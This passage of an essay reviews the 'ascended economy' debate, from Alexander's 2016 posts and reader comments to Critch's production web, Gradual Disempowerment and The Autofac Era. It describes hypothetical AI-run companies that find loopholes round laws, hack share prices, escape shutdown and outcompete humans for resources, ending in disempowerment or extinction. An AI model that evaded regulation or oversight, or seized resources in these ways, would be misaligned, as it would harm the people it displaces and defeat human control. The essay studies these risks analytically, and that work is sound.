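Small errors might also add up. If a hundred layers of suppliers separate a mine from any human customer, and each layer makes something slightly different from what the next one wants, the mine could end up doing something nobody wants. If each layer preserves 99% of the purpose passed to it, about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) is left after a hundred layers. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that the errors never cancel out and that nobody corrects them. In practice, a supplier that makes the wrong thing loses orders. Alexander's present-day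 example is a plan for floating platforms halfway between New York and London, which would let traders exploit the time light takes to cross the Atlantic. He isn't sure what human need they would serve.

Finally, people might give machines money and preferences of their own. A philanthropist could set up an automated charity that supports mathematics research. If it held 0.1% of the world's money, human preferences would still guide the other 99.9%, so Alexander thinks most of the economy would keep serving people unless something went wrong.

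But shares of wealth change. A commenter called Artir compared a company that pays dividends to human shareholders with one whose AI owner reinvests everything. In the steel example, a robot company that paid its shareholders one of its two spare tonnes would grow by 10% a generation instead of 20%. If the two companies started equal, the one with no humans to pay would be nearly six times as big after twenty generations. Or suppose that machines own 0.1% of all wealth and their wealth grows at 5% a year, while everybody else's grows at 3% because people spend some of their returns. Machines would own half of everything after about 360 years. This requires only an owner that never spends, not an accident or a badly designed loop. The mathematics charity wouldn't be such an owner if it actually paid for mathematics.

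Artir's argument seems to me the strongest in the discussion, and Alexander didn't respond to it. Artir saw two ways for humans to survive. They could own land and other resources that the machines needed, or they could forbid machines to own anything.

### Would people give up their companies?

Many readers thought that the law or greed already ruled out machine ownership. Jill asked why the rich would hand over their money and power. Alexander replied that most of the money comes from owning shares, not from being chief executive, so the rich would keep their shares and collect the profits while AIs ran their companies. Dan Simon pointed out that shareholders will want to keep a way to shut the AIs down, since they stand to lose their investment. Deiseach suspected that shareholders might not discover how much control they had lost until they first disagreed with the program.

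Deiseach's worry doesn't depend on who owns the shares, and a commenter called gathaung gave an example of how human owners can lose control of their companies. Alice runs company A and Bob runs company B. Each company holds 51% of the other, and outside investors hold the rest. Bob votes company B's shares to keep Alice in her job, and Alice votes company A's shares to keep Bob in his. Even if one investor bought all the outside shares, and so had a claim to all the profits, that investor couldn't vote either of them out. Many countries restrict such arrangements, but if programs replaced Alice and Bob, no person would control either company.

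Another commenter suggested that an automated company might buy back all its own shares. Leonard answered that an American company can't vote the shares it holds in itself or collect dividends on them. John Schilling suggested a more promising route through non-profit organisations such as Harvard University, which have no owners and can hold shares in ordinary companies. A dying billionaire who trusted an algorithm more than their family could leave it in charge of a foundation. Or a foundation's human trustees could gradually get used to approving whatever their advisory program suggested.

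If a company did end up with no owner, Luke the CIA stooge expected its rivals to fight over it as they would over an abandoned gold mine that was still producing gold. Psmith replied that a system able to protect its copper wire from thieves and cope with landslides might also be good at resisting a takeover. At that point, the dispute depends much more on how capable the AI is than on property law.

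Rick Hull doubted that AIs could have an economy. He relied on the economist Ludwig von Mises, who took economic activity to mean a sentient being acting to become more comfortable. Alexander asked whether tiny robots that ate the world to copy themselves would count as economic activity. They might not, but they would be just as dangerous.

### Why regulation turns into alignment

If people do keep the shares, Alexander thinks the outcome could be really good for a while, especially if governments or charities gave every citizen a few. The economy might grow so much faster than the population that companies would struggle to find anything useful to do for people. He imagines the very rich ordering glacier water from Pluto. The commenter blacktrance saw nothing wasteful in that, if it was what people wanted to buy.

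Alexander worries more about how the companies would behave. A company has the simple goal of making money. The public wants it to do so without wrecking the environment, using slave labour or taking over its regulators, which is much harder to define or measure. Laws help, but they conflict with the company's goal, so it looks for loopholes. An ascended corporation would have only the scruples somebody had programmed into it, and programming them correctly is the alignment problem. The political problem of regulating companies therefore becomes an unsolved scientific problem.

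Alexander's example is a company that could make money by paving over the Amazon. Brazil bans this, and the company's programmers tell it to obey local laws. The company still has the same reason to pave, so it looks for a way round the ban and will find one if it is clever enough. Bostrom had also doubted that one could control an AI by giving it a goal and then a list of prohibitions. Maximising shareholder value also doesn't necessarily mean keeping the shareholders alive, since a company might accept their deaths if other machines would buy the shares. Or it might hack the stock market, set its share price to infinity and never do anything again, which would be a corporate form of wireheading.

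Dan Simon asked what such companies could do to humanity that selfish people couldn't do already. A reader called ad gave a good answer. Unlike selfish humans, an AI can wipe out humanity without killing itself.

Alexander also thought that ascended corporations would be almost impossible to shut down. If a government banned Uber, someone could write a ride-sharing app that took payment in Bitcoin and used part of the fares to pay anyone who lent it computing power. The government could arrest the programmer, but to stop the app it would also have to arrest every driver and passenger. Aaron, another reader, replied that the government could make Apple and Google remove the app from their stores, and that few people would bother to get round this, leaving the service with too few users to be much use. Blacktrance thought an Uber that nobody could regulate sounded like a good thing. Alexander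 answered that 99% of fear of technology is stupid "until the moment it isn't and you accidentally destroy the world".

Aaron's reply and the rescue of The DAO's investors suggest that Alexander underestimated how much control people have over software companies that still depend on human users. FacelessCraven argued more generally that a company built to obey the law has no defence when the government changes the law. Changing the law would work best in the early years and much less well against a company that could outthink the government, which is the case that worries Alexander.

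Alexander doesn't expect any of this to happen, because he thinks a sudden take-off in a laboratory will come first. He writes that the scenario is "nowhere near weird enough to be the real future". Without such a take-off or ems, he thinks the world would end up with something like an ascended economy. The first couple of years probably wouldn't be so bad. People might even have a better chance of solving alignment than in a sudden take-off, because they could see the danger coming and many AIs would approach superintelligence at about the same time. But by then the most intelligent entities would be encrypted companies that nobody controlled, and he doubts that they would handle the transition well.

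### Hanson's silence on the loop

Hanson doesn't appear to have answered the follow-up directly. On Overcoming Bias he quotes the review's claim that companies can become more efficient by eliminating people "until finally humans aren't involved anywhere", but says nothing about who would own the companies or buy their products.

Hanson's defence of ems partly answers this objection. If ems keep most of their human nature, as he expects, they are customers as well as workers. They earn wages, rent hardware and want company and entertainment, so an em economy still serves somebody. But this holds only while human-like minds do the work, and Alexander assumes in his follow-up that they don't.

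## Later accounts of an economy that leaves people out

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) explains how automation spreads from one company to the whole economy, which Alexander's story of the battery company doesn't do. Critch, a mathematician who works on the dangers of AI, calls the resulting network of companies the "production web", and in every version of his story it ends up killing everyone. He credits Alexander with the term "ascended economy".

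### From management software to the production web

In the first version, technology companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flows and messages and recommends decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff directly, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms make deals fastest, so they trade more and more with one another. Together they cover materials, construction, property and utilities, and some have robots that can build almost anything. Eventually they need nothing from other companies. One of the automated firms adapts the software to do engineering, including work on the software itself, and within a few years nearly all the human workers have retired on generous terms.

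Unlike Alexander's steel and robot companies, which needed no human customers, the production web has plenty of them for most of the story. They protect it, because its goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered. The companies have also replaced banks with digital currencies, which leaves auditors no paper trail. By the time people agree that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies have less and less reason to please anyone, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need but machines don't.

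Critch then changes the order in a second version, where the software replaces engineers first and managers later. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so the strict countries relax their rules or stop mattering. Every version ends the same way, because people and institutions that work slowly are replaced by something faster.

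Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Shutting down one company would therefore achieve little, because another would take its place, and somebody would have to reduce the pressure on all of them.

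This is a useful answer to readers who hoped that one safeguard, such as a shareholder with an off switch, would be enough. But Critch wrote every version so that the regulators fall behind, and a version in which they kept up would end differently.

His last version is much faster and starts with organisations made of code, like The DAO. By the second year, these organisations are building factories that build factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its materials run out. The number of factories would grow sixfold each day, so one would become about 60 million in ten days.

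### Does the story need misaligned machines?

In the comments, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that Critch's management programs clearly weren't aligned with the people who owned them, so the story was about ordinary misalignment. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, added that an aligned company would also automate everything and trade with the fastest partners, but would use the proceeds for its shareholders, who would want food and oxygen. He asked why such a company would try to maximise production.

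Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. He imagined a board that meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct its course. The board drops the meetings because they slow the company down. It knows it is giving up some control and wishes other boards would stop doing the same, but the boards don't reach a deal. Critch therefore thought an extra researcher would do more good by working out how companies and countries could make such deals than by working on alignment.

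Christiano replied that a machine is a central example of misalignment if it satisfies its board on each decision while drifting away from what the board really wants. He is right about the word, and Critch had already agreed to use it, but Critch still explains well why a board might knowingly tolerate such a machine. A week after Critch's post, Christiano (2021) published a scenario he called similar in many ways, under the title *Another (outer) alignment failure story*.

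They also disagreed about whether owners who spend money on themselves would lose out to owners who only invest, as one of Alexander's readers had argued in 2016. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. Suppose the average owner saves 99% of their income and you save 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he said, your share of it will have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income saved, your share changes by a factor of

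G^(s/S − 1)

where G is the growth of the economy, s your saving rate and S the average. With Christiano's numbers this comes to 0.69, so you would lose only about a third, which makes his case better than he claimed. But the result depends heavily on thrift. Someone who saved half their income would end up with about 1% of their original share. They would also be about a hundred times richer than when they started.

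Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, doubted that governments would let this happen. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced more than $54 trillion of a world output of about $130 trillion. He argued that these governments were few enough to make a deal, and that honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that they were about to die. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race each other to extinction in this way within the century. Shulman's argument assumes that alignment works at least well enough to make the advisers honest.

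### When people stop earning wages

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of civilisation without any AI seizing power. Its idea of relative disempowerment is close to being a hundred times richer with a hundredth of the influence.

Their economic argument starts with consumer spending, which makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour, which has stayed at around 60% of GDP for more than a century. People mostly make things for other people, and their wages let them buy what others make. The economy serves people largely because it depends on their labour and spending. If AI does the work, wages disappear, and most people can no longer influence the economy by shopping, striking or choosing where to work.

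The 70% figure could also give people some warning of a closed loop. New mining robots count as investment, so if companies that build them for one another began to take over the economy, the consumer share of GDP should fall.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Alexander's 2016 writing for the idea that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves". On Slate Star Codex that year, he imagined companies "owned by robot capitalists". Kulveit and colleagues also cite Hanson's 2016 work when they explain why investors would prefer workers that can be copied and never tire.

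Their main addition is culture and the state. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which has given even dictators some reason to educate them and keep them healthy. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would need them much less. AI companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. In this scenario, the law weakens as the economy changes, whereas many of Alexander's readers expected it to stop machines from taking over the economy.

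In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer, but their share of wealth and decisions shrinks. Growth looks strong, but almost all of it eventually goes into things like vast computing centres serving goals no human cares about. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials or because companies stop making what people need when other customers pay more.

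The first condition can lead to the second. Suppose the price of farmland has kept pace with an economy that is now 10,000 times as large. The person who has become a hundred times richer can then buy only about a hundredth as much land as before. They could own many marvellous gadgets and still struggle to pay for food. If they already owned farmland, they would be protected from this for as long as the law upheld their title.

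### Who would own the machines?

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that people can still have an income after losing their wages. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs earn wages, copying will push their pay down towards the cost of their hardware, as in Hanson's em economy, and they will have little left to save. Governments could also tax that pay at more than 50%. Davidson expected wealth to become extremely concentrated, but among humans. He couldn't see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or the heads of AI companies would lose control if truthful AI told them what was coming. He guessed that the chance that everyone would lose power even if alignment were solved was about a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

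Jan Kulveit answered in the comments that ownership is less secure than it looks. An index fund may not keep up with an economy that is changing radically, and property rights last only as long as a state enforces them. Income can also belong to someone in name only, as when Britain's tax office collects money for the King, who has almost no say in how the government spends it.

Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does now, since property already depends on the state. One of Kulveit's co-authors had a good answer: someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. If nobody can earn a wage, everyone is in the pensioner's position.

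The same co-author pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another commenter replied that such rules would keep AIs out at least as effectively. The restriction helps explain how a few humans, but not machines, could pull ahead of everyone else.

David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, compared this to the Industrial Revolution in an interview with Robert Wiblin. The English aristocracy had owned the land and had the political connections, yet it mostly missed out on the new wealth. This counts against the hope that owning land will be enough to keep humans powerful, although the people who made the new fortunes were human too. Duvenaud also mentioned kings who became figureheads, but one of Davidson's readers objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were executed,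 which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual decline.

Davidson noticed that the paper says little about how AIs would come to own capital. Apart from the remark it credits to Alexander, it mostly shows that people would stop earning, and Davidson is right that this isn't enough. A co-author suggested a better mechanism in the comments. An owner might accept a deal in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI takes over and does as it pleases. This could happen even if the AI followed its instructions perfectly. If enough owners took such deals, the others would have to match them or fall behind. One of Alexander's readers had asked why the rich would ever hand over their money. The co-author's answer is at least believable, though it works only for owners who don't much care what happens afterward.

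### Why automate the customer?

*The Autofac Era* (2025), a LessWrong post, offers a more cheerful forecast in which people stay at the centre of the economy as its customers. The title comes from a 1955 Philip K. Dick story about factories that copy themselves and never stop delivering consumer goods. In this forecast, AI would be able to do almost all mental work within three years and almost all physical work a year or two later. The economy would then double every one to three years. Governments would invest in private companies and pay everyone an income from the proceeds, and even people living on that income alone would be rich by today's standards.

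All this assumes that AI has no desires of its own. A tool has no use for a yacht or soccer practice, so an economy of tools makes sense only if people want what it produces. The author gave 70% odds that nobody would build AI with its own motivation within five years, and expected the era without such AI to last only five to ten years.

The post doesn't draw on Alexander, but a commenter quoted the battery company and asked why the Autofac forecast was any more plausible. The author replied that nobody has a good reason to automate consumption, since consumption is why anyone produces anything. When part of an economy starts to serve only itself, "it collapses and we call it a bubble". The author accepted that an economy that was one giant bubble might sustain itself, but couldn't see how the smaller bubbles would survive long enough to merge.

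This argument works well against the loops that Alexander thought might form by accident. A bubble bursts when investors want their money back and can't find buyers, and the owners of such a loop would soon want their money back too.

It works less well against arrangements people make on purpose. Alexander's philanthropist, who leaves money to an automated charity for mathematics, has a good reason to automate consumption, and the charity will never ask for its money back. A machine owner that reinvests everything postpones consumption for ever rather than automating it. Its companies could sell people useful things at a fair profit every year, so there would be no bubble to burst, and its share of the economy would still grow.

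Other commenters disputed the idea that the economy needs ordinary people as customers. One argued that an alliance of money, power and AI would create all the demand it needed by trying to expand and win arms races. Another called it a common fallacy that the economy collapses unless the rich share their money. In this commenter's view, the rich would buy palaces and rockets, or invest, and the factories would make different things.

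The second commenter is right, and the author fell back on arguing that billions of dispossessed people could attack the machines, so the owners would have to pay them off. This could well be true at first, but the payments would depend on people remaining dangerous, and the first commenter expected AI weapons to end that threat.

Alexander doesn't appear to have written at length about the ascended economy again. *The Autofac Era* recommends *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped write in 2025, as a better-researched picture of the future. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI lets a robot economy spread around humanity for a while, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way. The superintelligence comes before the automated economy, as Alexander expected in 2016.
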